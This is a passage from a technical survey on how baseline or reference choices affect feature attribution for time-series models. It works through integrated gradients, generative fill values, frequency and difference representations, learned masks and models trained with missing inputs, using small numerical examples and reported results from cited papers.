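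The detector that squares the jump between steps 2 and 3 shows what the masks change. Its output is 0 for a flat series such as (2, 2, 2, 2). Plain integrated gradients scales all four values together, so the series stays flat and every step gets zero credit. Now suppose the masks scale steps 2 and 3 independently, each half of the time.

| Steps scaled from zero | Steps 2 and 3 at the start | Output at the start | Credit to step 2 | Credit to step 3 |
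|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 only | 0, 2 | 4 | −4 | – |
| Step 3 only | 2, 0 | 4 | – | −4 |
| TIMING average | | | −2 | −2 |

The negative credits make sense because the detector would have fired if either step had been at zero while the other stayed at 2. The output stayed at 0 because the two values matched. Jang and colleagues designed TIMING to reveal such effects.

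The example also shows why TIMING loses completeness. Its attributions sum to −4, but completeness would require a sum of 0, because the outputs for the series and for an all-zero series are both 0. Within each row, the credits sum to f(x) − f(M ⊙ x). But TIMING averages step 2 over the first and second rows and step 3 over the first and third. Because the two averages use different sets of references, their sum doesn't correspond to the difference in output between the series and any single reference.

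Jang and colleagues also expect TIMING to ease the off-distribution problem, because the kept values bring each blend closer to the actual series. The blend is closer in distance but not necessarily in shape, since any boundary between a kept and a scaled segment can create a jump. TIMING could find the effect in the example only by giving the detector such a jump, which the flat series doesn't contain. Longer segments have fewer boundaries for the same number of kept cells, which may partly explain why segments did slightly better than single points in their masking test.

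### References computed from the explained model

A generator needs training data and brings its own errors. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, derives the reference from the explained model alone. Tan points out that a reference can be uninformative to people, to the data set or to the model, and that most proposals aim at people. A black image, for example, is informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan's reference is the input about which the classifier is most uncertain:

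$$x' = \arg\max_x H\big(p(x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy H is largest when all classes have the same probability. A program finds x′ by starting from some input and repeatedly changing it in the direction that raises H. It does this once per model and uses the same x′ for every explanation.

Tan tested the idea on artificial tables, handwritten digits and small photographs, but not on time series. To limit the search, the first two tests gave every cell the same value, which in a time series would be a flat line at a level that depends on the model. In the artificial tables, where Tan knew which features mattered, the level with the highest entropy was close to the one that gave the most accurate explanations. The digits had no known correct explanation, so Tan combined several attribution methods into a standard. The best level was again near the entropy peak,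 and it shifted the same way when the peak was away from zero. This may explain why zero often works, since some networks have their peak near zero. The evidence from the digits is weaker, because an explanation can agree with other attribution methods and still be wrong.

Maximum entropy also doesn't always determine a unique reference. A classifier based on the original jump detector would be equally uncertain about every flat line, so the search would stop at a level that depends on where it started. Tan argues that a reference generated from a trained model reflects the distribution of the model's training data. This seems optimistic, because a classifier can learn to separate the classes without learning what a whole heartbeat looks like. A forecaster that outputs a single number has no class probabilities, so the method would need another definition of uncertainty.

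*FRInGe* builds on Tan's idea but fixes only the reference prediction, with equal probability for every class. It starts at the explained input and gradually changes it until the model's prediction approaches this target. The intermediate predictions follow the shortest route between p, the prediction for the input, and the uniform prediction q, in a geometry that works with square roots of probabilities:

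$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin\big((1-\alpha)\theta\big)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}, \qquad \theta = \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_c\, q_c}$$

Squaring s(α) gives the target prediction at each waypoint. With two classes and a prediction of 90% to 10%, the halfway target is about 72% to 28%. At each waypoint, the method changes the input slightly to bring the prediction closer to the target. It limits how far the input and the prediction may move in one step, and it penalises rough changes. It multiplies each cell's change by the gradient at every step and adds up the products to get the cell's credit. The credits therefore sum, up to numerical error, to the difference between the output for the original input and the output at the end of the search. The search may end before the prediction reaches equal probabilities.

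The tests covered six networks, all on ImageNet photographs. The method penalizes roughness because tiny, speckled changes that a person wouldn't notice can alter a network's prediction. For an ECG, the same penalty might flatten the sharp main spike of a heartbeat. According to the paper, other kinds of data need their own penalties and separate validation.

Zhang and colleagues object to deriving the integration path from the model being explained. They train a separate generative model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images, run it backwards from the explained image to a matching piece of noise, and integrate gradients along that path. In the ideal case the path is a straight line, so the method amounts to integrated gradients with a different noise reference for each input. But they acknowledge that images along the path come from distributions between noise and data,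 so this method doesn't guarantee plausible inputs either.

### Values that their neighbours give away

When a value can be predicted from the rest of the series, a good generator restores it, so the model's output stays the same even if the model depends on that value. For example, a model might return the value at step 4 of the smooth series (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and ignore the others. If that value is removed, the generator fills in 4 again and the output does not change.

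| Fill value for step 4 | Series the model receives | Output | Credit to step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (1, 2, 3, 0, 5) | 0 | 4 |
| Mean of the series | (1, 2, 3, 3, 5) | 3 | 1 |
| Interpolation between steps 3 and 5 | (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 4 | 0 |
| Continuation of the trend from steps 2 and 3 | (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 4 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, but the credit for the only value it uses falls from 4 to 0 as the fill value becomes more plausible. The other steps get no credit either, so the explanation would suggest that an output of 4 does not depend on any time step.

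Real series are noisier, so the effect is only partial. In a normally distributed series where each value depends directly only on the previous one and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, the neighbours on both sides predict a missing value with a typical error of about 0.32 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.99, the error falls to about 0.10. Typical credit for a value that the model uses would shrink to roughly a third or a tenth, respectively, of what a mean fill gives. A higher sampling rate makes neighbouring samples more alike, so the same physical signal would receive less credit per value.

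FIT can make the opposite error because it keeps the reading it scores. Suppose a monitor stores the same heart rate in two channels and the model uses only the first. When FIT scores the second channel, the generator can recover the first from it exactly. The prediction doesn't change, so FIT gives the full score to a channel the model ignores.

These errors matter when a sensor fails. In the table above, a corrupted reading at step 4 would pass straight into the output, even though that reading is scored as unimportant when the fill values are generated.

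### The reply from users of generators

Users of generators can answer that they are measuring how much information a reading adds, and that a predictable reading adds none. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest using FIT to find the smallest set of observations that approximates the prediction well. A hospital that wants to order fewer blood tests needs such a set, and for that purpose a duplicate channel can reasonably stand in for the original. Tan mentions the underlying dispute over whether explanations should be true to the data or to the model.

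Leung and colleagues argue that later observations of a channel depend on earlier ones, so removing a single observation does not isolate its importance. They therefore remove more than one value, and WinIT's subtraction of two windows is meant to solve this redundancy problem. Consider the series (1, 1, 5, 5), a model that returns the last value, and a generator that repeats the last value it has seen.

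| Steps removed | Generated values | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |

Step 4 gets 0, step 3 gets 4 − 0 = 4, and step 2 gets 4 − 4 = 0. The credit no longer disappears, but it all goes to step 3, which the model never uses. WinIT has identified when the new information arrived. That would help a doctor find when a patient's condition changed, but it would lead an engineer who wants to know which readings can break the model to protect the wrong one.

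Removing whole windows helps only if the generator can't predict the removed values. In the series (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), a generator that continues the trend restores steps 4 and 5 as easily as step 4 alone. The approach works best for events that can't be predicted from earlier values, such as the random spikes in the tests by Leung and colleagues.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines redundancy between parts of a recording. During a heart attack, the ST segment of an ECG is often raised in some leads and lowered in the opposite ones. Either pattern alone may be sufficient to preserve a classifier's prediction, so a method that looks for sufficient evidence could select both. But if the classifier relies mainly on the raised segment, only masking that segment changes the prediction. Ma and colleagues therefore also test whether evidence is necessary.

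TimePNS translates the series into hidden factors, sets one factor to a reference value at one moment, and calculates how the change would spread to other factors and later times. It then translates the result back into a series for the classifier. This can remove an event together with its traces in neighbouring steps, which replacing single values can't do. The method still needs a reference value, but for a factor that nobody can measure directly. Testing for necessity can also miss patterns that the classifier uses. If either of two patterns is enough to trigger an alarm and both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so neither counts as necessary.

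Better generators won't remove the underlying conflict. When the neighbours determine a value exactly, every series with a different value in that position is off-distribution. A method that accepts only plausible inputs therefore can't test whether the model uses that value, and a method that tries other values has to rely on outputs that may mean little. The gradient avoids replacing the value, and in the series (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) it correctly gives 1 for step 4 and 0 for the other steps. But it measures the effect of changing one step slightly while its neighbours stay fixed, and a perfectly smooth series never changes that way either.

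## Changing the representation so that zero means absence

Rezaei and Liu keep the zeros and change what they represent, instead of choosing or generating better replacement values. They explain the model in terms of changes or other quantities that have a natural zero. For example, a temperature change of zero means that the temperature stayed the same, whereas a temperature of zero is an ordinary reading.

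### An extra layer in front of the model

Suppose a model M takes a series x, and a reversible map F turns x into new coordinates z = F(x), such as the changes from one time step to the next. Rezaei and Liu put the inverse map in front of the model:

$$M'(z) = M\big(F^{-1}(z)\big)$$

The new model M′ takes the coordinates z, rebuilds the series and passes it to the old model, so it makes the same predictions without retraining. An attribution method run on M′ gives each new coordinate one score, and a reference of zeros now sets those coordinates to zero.

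The idea is older than their paper. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) defined Shapley explanations over frequencies and summary statistics of a series. The direct forerunner is DFT-LRP, which Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. It puts an inverse Fourier transform in front of the network so that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can score frequencies instead of time steps. LRP passes the output backwards through the network and keeps the total score the same at every layer.

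Vielhaben and colleagues showed why this can be useful by adding noise to every spoken "zero" in a set of recorded digits. A network trained on these recordings classified 98% of noisy samples as zero, whatever the digit. The attribution scores for time steps only faintly indicated that the network relied on the noise, as the silence before and after the digit received some credit. When the scores were calculated for frequencies instead, they were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

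### Four representations and their zeros

Rezaei and Liu propose four main representations:

| Representation | What one coordinate measures | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Strength and phase of one oscillation over the whole series | That oscillation is absent |
| Time-frequency | The same, within one short window | That oscillation is absent from that window |
| Minimum set to zero | Height above the lowest value of the series | The series is at its lowest value |
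| Differences | Change since the previous time step | Nothing changed |

The last two are reversible only if they also store the level of the series. The difference representation keeps the first value, followed by the changes. The minimum-zero representation subtracts the minimum from every value and stores that minimum in an extra coordinate at the end.

Rezaei and Liu intend the minimum-zero representation for power use and event counts, and differences for heartbeats, hand movements and series with a trend. In an artificial series with large, slow fluctuations, a small pattern determined the class. Occlusion missed this pattern when applied to the values but located it when applied to the differences.

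A later version of their paper adds a fifth representation, which splits a series into components such as a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. The inverse map adds the components together, so all components have the same gradient at any given time step. Rezaei and Liu therefore remove each component in turn and multiply its attributions by the resulting drop in the model's confidence.

The jump detector from the first section, which subtracts the second value from the third, shows what a change of representation does to an explanation. In frequency terms, numbering the steps from n = 0, its series (2, 2, 6, 2) is

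$$x_n = 3 - 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi n}{2}\right) + (-1)^n$$

This is a level of 3, a wave that repeats every four steps and a wave that repeats every two. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros then gives the following credits:

| Representation | Coordinates | Credits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2, 2, 6, 2 | 0, −2, 6, 0 | 4 |
| Differences | 2, 0, 4, −4 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 4 |
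| Minimum set to zero | 0, 0, 4, 0; stored minimum 2 | 0, 0, 4, 0; 0 | 4 |
| Frequency | Level 3; four-step wave; two-step wave | 0; 2; 2 | 4 |

The differences put all 4 units on the jump, which is the explanation most people would want. The frequency version is equally correct but much less helpful, because it needs two waves to represent the jump.

### Nine methods on eight data sets

Rezaei and Liu tested nine attribution methods on two network architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime, trained on eight data sets. Their two main measures were faithfulness and sparsity. To measure faithfulness, they set every coordinate with a non-negligible attribution to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. Sparsity is 1 if a single coordinate gets all the attribution and 0 if every coordinate gets the same amount. They regard sparser explanations as easier to interpret.

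The table shows their results for integrated gradients on ResNet, with faithfulness first and sparsity in brackets. They did not report sparsity where faithfulness was below 50%, or time-frequency results for the shorter series.

| Data set | Original values | Frequency | Time-frequency | Differences | Minimum at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | 88% (0.87) | 96% (0.86) | 75% (0.93) | 90% (0.88) | 91% (0.76) |
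| FordA (engine noise) | 51% (0.58) | 98% (0.90) | 90% (0.83) | 51% (0.43) | 51% (0.40) |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 50% (0.48) | 64% (0.88) | – | 70% (0.69) | 54% (0.60) |
| ECGFiveDays | 39% (–) | 83% (0.63) | – | 96% (0.82) | 96% (0.42) |
| ECG5000 | 5% (–) | 54% (0.76) | – | 100% (0.80) | 100% (0.37) |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 52% (0.94) | 60% (0.80) | 100% (0.95) | 84% (0.96) | 51% (0.96) |
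| ElectricDevices | 100% (0.67) | 98% (0.54) | – | 99% (0.64) | 75% (0.77) |
| Earthquakes | 82% (0.85) | 100% (0.58) | 100% (0.77) | 90% (0.68) | 77% (0.90) |

The sparsest representation is mostly the one they predicted: differences for ECGs, frequencies for engine noise, and the minimum-zero version for appliances and earthquakes. They had also expected differences to suit GunPoint, but frequencies were sparser. They attribute this to hand movements containing only low frequencies.

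That exception shows a weakness of sparsity as a measure. A frequency that is absent from the recording equals its reference of zero, so integrated gradients always gives it an attribution of zero. A recording with only a few frequencies will therefore have a sparse explanation in the frequency representation, whatever the network has learned. This makes sparsity only weak evidence about what the network uses, though it is still a good reason to prefer one picture over another.

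The faithfulness scores are also hard to compare across columns, because "set to zero" means different things in different columns. On FordA, 23 of the 27 scores for original values, differences and the minimum-zero version are 51% or 52%, almost regardless of the attribution method. FordA has two classes of similar size, so the classifier probably put all the masked series in the same class, which would change the prediction for about half of them however good or bad the explanation was.

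The 98% for frequencies on FordA is much stronger evidence, because assigning every masked series to one class could not change that many predictions. The attribution is concentrated on a few frequencies, and removing them changes nearly every prediction, as one would expect if the network recognises engine faults by their pitch.

On ECG5000, the rise from 5% to 100% is harder to interpret because setting differences to zero can displace the rest of the heartbeat. The network's output may then change because the series no longer looks like an ECG. In their comparison of representations, Vielhaben and colleagues warn that setting coordinates to zero creates artefacts as well as removing information, and that the artefacts may be worse in one representation than in another.

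### The stored minimum

The minimum-zero representation addresses the artefacts that Rezaei and Liu found in appliance data. For example, it converts the normalised appliance series (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) to (0, 0, 0, 2.31) and stores the minimum, −0.58, separately. For a model that returns the last value of the original series, integrated gradients attributes 2.31 to the last step and −0.58 to the stored minimum, which sum to the output of 1.73.

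Rezaei and Liu ignore the score of the stored minimum. They explain that changing this one coordinate moves the whole series, so most methods give it a very large attribution. The remaining credit of 2.31 matches the difference between the output for the series and the output for a flat line at −0.58, the idle level, instead of the output for all zeros. For a linear model, deleting the score therefore moves the reference to the idle level. For a nonlinear model, the match is only approximate because the method still computed its gradients along the path from the normalised zero.

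An analyst can get the same benefit more openly by setting the reference for the stored minimum to its actual value. The reference is then a flat line at the idle level, and the credits sum to the correct difference with none left out. Rezaei and Liu acknowledge that using the minimum as the reference for the original values gives a similar explanation for some methods, such as DeepLIFT and occlusion. They prefer their representation because it also covers methods that have no reference, such as the plain gradient. But when the minimum is held fixed, raising a value's height above it is the same as raising the value itself, so the gradient for that value can't change. Their ResNet results agree with this, since the sparsity of plain gradients is 0.68 on LargeKitchenAppliances and 0.70 on Earthquakes for both the original values and the minimum-zero version.

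### Integrated gradients for frequencies and components

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, work out integrated gradients for any map T that is invertible and differentiable. Their main technical problem is that Fourier coefficients are complex numbers. With z as the coordinates of the explained series and ẑ as those of the reference, their method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, computes

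$$\mathrm{IG}_k = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\!\left[\frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\bigg|_{\hat z + \alpha(z-\hat z)} (z_k - \hat z_k)\right] d\alpha$$

A complex coefficient has a real part p and an imaginary part q, which measure how much of a cosine and a sine the series contains. Applying ordinary integrated gradients to p and q separately and adding the two results gives the same number as the formula, and completeness still holds. The formula's factor of 2 cancels a factor of ½ in the definition of a complex derivative.

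Their clearest application is to a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Arm movements add oscillations to the signal. Each time step mixes pulse and movement, so credit for individual time steps can't separate the two, but credit for individual frequencies can. In one recording, the network's estimate was off by only 0.93 beats per minute, and the credit fell on the true heart rate and twice that frequency, as it should for a pulse. In another, the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, and the credit fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

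Kechris and colleagues checked this on recordings from 15 people by removing the 3.125% of coordinates with the most credit. Removing frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by an average of 66.4 beats per minute, compared with 10.1 for removing time steps. This comparison favours frequencies, because removing one frequency alters the whole recording while removing one time step alters a single value. Removing randomly chosen frequencies is a fairer comparison, and it changed the estimate by only 8.5 beats per minute. The method therefore finds frequencies that matter to the network, although ranking frequencies by strength alone might also have beaten a random choice.

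Kechris and colleagues also explain forecasts from TimesFM, a time-series foundation model (a large forecasting model that works on new series without retraining). They split an artificial series into a trend and a seasonal part. For a forecast one step ahead, the trend received a credit of 7.5 and the seasonal part −1.96, both close to the true values. Further ahead, the forecast error grew from 0.2 to 2.14. The trend's credit was then off by 21% and the seasonal part's by only 5.1%, so they conclude that the model underestimates the trend. This conclusion depends on the reference, because the credits sum to the difference between the model's forecast for the series and its forecast for an all-zero series. Comparing the credits with the true trend and seasonal values therefore makes sense only if the all-zero forecast is close to zero.

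### Learned masks over time and frequency

Masks that an optimiser learns can also work in new coordinates. In September 2026, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), introduced XACT, which learns how much of each time-frequency coefficient to keep. If g is the transform and M now stands for a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, the classifier receives

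$$x^{M} = g^{-1}\big(g(x) \odot M\big)$$

The training objective rewards masks that preserve the prediction, keep few coefficients and vary smoothly over time and frequency. An optional fourth term penalises a mask for keeping coefficients with almost no energy. A coefficient with a mask value of 0 becomes zero, so the formula still contains a fill value, although no one has to choose it.

Frehr and colleagues tested XACT on artificial telephone tones. Each keypad key produces two frequencies, which appeared in one of ten short windows together with up to four irrelevant tones and some noise. XACT ranked the two correct coefficients highest 97.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE, which averages over 10,000 random masks, and 83.6% for LRP with an extra transform layer. On average precision, which scores the whole ranking, XACT and FreqRISE were nearly tied at 0.970 and 0.969.

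This is close to an ideal case for a reference of zeros, because a coefficient of zero means that nobody played that tone. On spoken digits and sleep recordings, no method was best on every measure. On the sleep data, XACT's explanations were more concentrated than FreqRISE's, but the coefficients it retained preserved the predictions less well (0.717 against 0.923 in the version with equal time windows).

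The energy term also discourages explanations from including quiet regions. Frehr and colleagues justify this by noting that credit there is hard to interpret and often reflects noise. That assumption is sensible for a spoken digit, but if a classifier recognises a sleep stage partly by the lack of some rhythm, the penalty steers the mask away from relevant evidence.

Setting a coefficient to zero does not always remove the information it holds. XACT also works with the continuous wavelet transform, in which neighbouring coefficients overlap and partly store the same information. If the mask sets one of them to zero, its neighbours restore some of the deleted content when g⁻¹ rebuilds the series. Generated fill values have a similar problem when a missing value can be inferred from its neighbours.

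The width of the time windows affects the attribution. In an artificial test by Vielhaben and colleagues, a network had to detect certain frequencies in a steady signal. The network and its predictions stayed the same while the window width varied. With a Fourier transform of the whole signal, 94% of the positive credit fell on the correct frequencies. With windows of half, a quarter and a tenth of the signal's length, the share was 80%, 67% and 36%, because short windows can't separate similar frequencies.

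### The same end point in new coordinates

All the representations of Rezaei and Liu have something in common: their inverse maps are linear. Adding up differences, adding waves together and adding a stored minimum back to each value are all multiplications by a fixed matrix A:

$$F^{-1}(z) = A z$$

A reference of zeros in the new coordinates therefore produces the series A · 0 = 0, which is the same all-zero series as before. The points on the way there don't change either. At position α on the line from zero to z, the original model receives

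$$A(\alpha z) = \alpha A z = \alpha x$$

These are the scaled-down copies of x that plain integrated gradients uses. If ḡᵢ is the average gradient of the original model for time step i along this line, the chain rule gives each new coordinate a credit of

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = z_k \sum_i A_{ik}\, \bar g_i, \qquad \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_i x_i\, \bar g_i = M(x) - M(0)$$

The total credit is the same in every representation, as in the table for the jump detector, but the new coordinates divide it differently. Kechris and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for the Fourier transform, where their method amounts to a virtual inspection layer on top of ordinary integrated gradients.

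Rescaling each measurement separately does not change the attributions, as long as the reference is rescaled in the same way. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Its attributions stay the same if the reference is still the same physical temperature. Switching to differences or frequencies does change the attributions, because each difference or frequency combines several measurements.

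The objections to using the all-zero series as an end point therefore still apply after the change of representation. An ECG classifier that treats a line of zeros as a stopped heart still does so when the zeros are given as frequency coefficients. The blends are just as unrealistic, and the explanation still accounts for the difference between the model's output and its output for a flat line at zero.

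Changing the representation can affect the conclusion, as it did for an ECG classifier that Vielhaben and colleagues examined. The classifier sorts single heartbeats into five classes with 95.3% accuracy. When they computed attributions over time steps, the credit for a normal beat seemed to fall on the main spike, as a cardiologist would hope. When they used frequencies, a large part of the credit went to frequency zero, which is the mean of the recording. The mean ranked first in 44.3% of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network often relies on the mean instead of the features cardiologists use.

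That is a valuable warning, and the explanation over time steps did not reveal it. But the size of the credit depends on where zero lies on the voltage scale. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) considers two networks that make identical predictions, although one receives every input with a constant added and compensates for it internally. Multiplying gradients by inputs gives the two networks different explanations, and integrated gradients can also do so, depending on the reference. If the ECG classifier received such a constant and compensated for it, the mean and its credit would change, but the predictions would not. Testing the classifier on beats with shifted means would show more directly how much it depends on the mean.

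A nonlinear map can change the end point, though not necessarily for the better. Kechris and colleagues also use the complex cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of a series' Fourier transform and then transforms it back. The all-zero series has no cepstrum, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A cepstrum of all zeros implies that every frequency has the same strength and phase, so it corresponds to a series with a single spike at the first time step. On a set of movement recordings, the cepstral version scored 1.230 in a masking test where TIMING scored 0.602, but the higher score doesn't show that the spike is a sensible way to represent absence.

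### When a program removes one coordinate

Occlusion behaves differently, because it sets one coordinate to zero while the others keep their actual values. The model can then receive a series that it would never have received with the original coordinates. In the jump example, the differences are (2, 0, 4, −4). Removing the jump gives (2, 0, 0, −4), and adding these up produces

$$(2,\; 2,\; 2,\; -2)$$

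The output falls from 4 to 0, so the jump gets a credit of 4. Removing the jump this way is more natural than putting a zero at step 3, which gives (2, 2, 0, 2) and turns the jump into a fall. But it also unintentionally changes the last value from 2 to −2, which would mean that the appliance generates electricity if these are power readings.

In a longer series, every later value would shift by the same amount. If a program removes the rise of a heartbeat's main spike but keeps the fall, the rest of the recording sits too low. The example avoids this problem because the jump detector ignores the last step. If a model also used the later level, a single score would combine the effects of losing the jump and shifting the values after it. Removing a frequency spreads the change differently, by subtracting a wave from the entire recording.

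The choice of representation also changes the inputs used to compute Shapley values, because that calculation runs the model on mixtures in which some coordinates are zero. For a nonlinear model, this can change the information the method gets about the model as well as how it divides the credit.

### What a zero in better units can and cannot do

The new coordinates make each zero easier to interpret. A user can understand a credit of 2 for the two-step wave as the effect of a rhythm that might have been absent. A credit of −2 for a temperature reading, measured from zero on an arbitrary scale, is much harder to use. Kechris and colleagues caution that a poorly chosen representation can also produce clean-looking but misleading maps, so the user still needs to know the field.

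With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to inputs that are zero, so changing the representation changes which parts of the signal it misses. This is a problem even when zero means absence, because absence can be what the model detects. For example, a detector for stuck sensors raises an alarm when successive readings don't change. If the series is represented as differences between successive readings, the unchanged readings become zeros and get no credit, even though they are the reason for the alarm.

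The representations also gather the level of a series into one coordinate: the first value for differences, frequency zero for the Fourier transform, and the stored minimum for the minimum-zero version. Zero has a clear meaning for all the other coordinates, but the level has the same problem as before. If a model returned step 3 of (2, 2, 6, 2), attribution in the difference representation would assign 4 units to the jump and 2 to the first value. Because the first value represents the level of the whole series, a map drawn over time would highlight step 1, which the model never uses.

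This does narrow the choice, because setting every change to zero makes the reference a flat line and leaves only its height to decide. Setting the first value's reference to 2 instead of 0 gives (2, 2, 2, 2), which the analyst can defend if 2 is the appliance's idle level.

Instead of a flat line, the analyst can use the explained series with certain components filtered out. Kechris and colleagues give this as an example of a reference that was hard to define before their method. For the heart-rate network, it could be the same recording without the frequencies of the arm movement. Those frequencies would then receive all the credit, and the total would show how much the movement changed the estimate. Kechris and colleagues used only the all-zero reference in their experiments and left other references to future work.

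## Models that can be run with inputs left out

Most models need a number in every cell, so someone has to design a replacement for any withheld measurement, even if the replacement comes from a filtered copy of the explained series. Some researchers see the need for a complete input as the real problem. If a model could predict from whatever inputs are present, an attribution method could leave out a measurement without replacing it.

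### A mask token with a trained meaning

Some language models can already be run with inputs left out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model learns to restore hidden tokens (words or parts of words), whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. For each block of text, the training procedure draws a random share between 0 and 1, replaces about that share of the tokens with a special mask token, and trains the model to recover the originals. The model is therefore trained on text with anywhere from almost none to almost all of its tokens missing.

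Madsen and colleagues use the embedding of the mask token, m, as the reference for integrated gradients. A token with embedding e gets the score

$$\mathrm{IG} = (e - m)^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(m + \alpha (e - m)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Some researchers argue that the mask token is a learned representation of "no information at this position". Models that only predict the next token have no such representation. For them, a zero embedding or a padding token is outside the training distribution, although Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero embedding in 2017.

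During training, each position holds either a real token or the mask token, never a blend of the two. The model is therefore trained on the mask token but not on the points between it and a real token, although Madsen and colleagues describe the line between them as a path of states the model was trained on. Occlusion with the mask token would avoid these blends. Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability metrics evaluate the model's internal concepts, not these input scores, so the case for using the mask token as a reference rests mainly on the training procedure.

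### A forecaster trained with gaps

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents SHAPformer, a forecaster that can run with inputs left out. It reads a week of hourly electricity load along with calendar and weather variables, and predicts the next 168 hours. Choosing a reference is especially hard for calendar variables. Every weekday is equally common, so none is neutral, and setting every day to Monday creates a week that can't exist. If the reference for the holiday variable is an ordinary day, the variable always gets zero credit on ordinary days.

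SHAPformer is a Transformer, a network that combines information from different time steps through attention. It gives each step j a relevance score aⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

To withhold a step, the program sets the step's score to −∞, which makes its weight zero. If three steps have exponentials of 1, 2 and 1, their weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Withholding the second changes the weights to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the remaining steps get larger weights and no fill value is needed. A similar layer lets the program withhold a whole variable, such as temperature.

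An ordinary Transformer might behave arbitrarily when a day of input is missing, so Hertel and colleagues train SHAPformer with some inputs masked. On real data, the inputs form 13 groups: seven days of past load and six other variables. Each group has a 50% chance of being masked in each training example. If the draws are independent, all 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets are equally likely, and only about one example in 8,192 has complete inputs. Even so, SHAPformer's forecast error on complete inputs is only about 1% higher than that of the same Transformer trained without masking (265.9 versus 263.1 megawatts), though training took about 13 times as long.

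Because training minimises the squared error, the best forecast from a subset S is the average outcome given the inputs in S:

$$f(S) \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid x_S\,]$$

This resembles Lundberg and Lee's definition of v(S), except that it averages the actual future load Y instead of a model's output. SHAPformer estimates this average in a single run, without drawing fill values.

SHAPformer assigns the holiday variable a positive attribution on ordinary December weekdays. Without that variable, the model apparently predicts a low load because so much of December is holiday season, so including the fact that the day is not a holiday raises the forecast. Using an ordinary day as the reference would have hidden this effect.

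### Comparison with sampled fill values

Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer with two methods that draw fill values from the training data. They applied both methods to the Transformer trained on complete inputs. One method samples each of the 2,184 input values separately, so it can produce 30 °C in winter or put Friday noon right after Monday midnight. The other uses the same 13 groups as SHAPformer and draws a whole day of load at a time.

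| Method | Model runs per explanation, real data | Time, real data | Time, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values sampled separately | 4,368,000 | 484 s | 1,124 s |
| Groups sampled together | 26,000 | 3.5 s | 7.8 s |
| SHAPformer | 8,192 | 0.6 s | 21.9 s |

SHAPformer was slower than grouped sampling on the artificial data. It had a larger network there and one more group, which doubles the number of subsets. But it covers every subset, while the sampling methods use ten random orders.

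The artificial data also followed known rules, so Hertel and colleagues could compute Shapley values for the rules themselves. SHAPformer's importance scores were close to these values, except that they underestimated the month's importance. Both sampling methods were further off, particularly for past load, hour and weekday.

This comparison favours SHAPformer, because the sampling methods explained a different network, an ordinary Transformer, which may depend on different inputs. The standard also describes relationships in the data, which a model learns when it is trained on random subsets. The result therefore doesn't show that using sampled fill values gives wrong attributions for the ordinary Transformer. Applying the sampling methods to SHAPformer would have separated the effect of the fill values from the effect of the network.

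Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be true to a model without matching their standard. But they argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data, because SHAPformer learns to predict from any of several correlated inputs. A small example casts doubt on this argument. Suppose two meters on the same line both read 1, the average reading is 0, and the correct forecast equals the reading. A model trained with gaps could use the first meter whenever it is present and the second meter otherwise.

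| Meters present | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Each meter gets a Shapley value of ½, but when both are present, the second has no effect on the forecast. If the second meter broke and read 9, the forecast would still be 1, whereas a reading of 9 from the first would change it to 9. The scores correctly summarise the model's behaviour over all subsets, but they don't show which faulty input would change today's forecast. Scores based on generated fill values have the same limitation, because a model trained with gaps learns to compensate for missing inputs much as a generator does.

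### Explaining load forecasts from two foundation models

Many time-series foundation models accept histories of different lengths and different sets of covariates (additional variables such as temperature), so an analyst can leave out inputs without retraining the model. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) does this with Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which forecast the next day's hourly load for TransnetBW, a grid operator in southwestern Germany.

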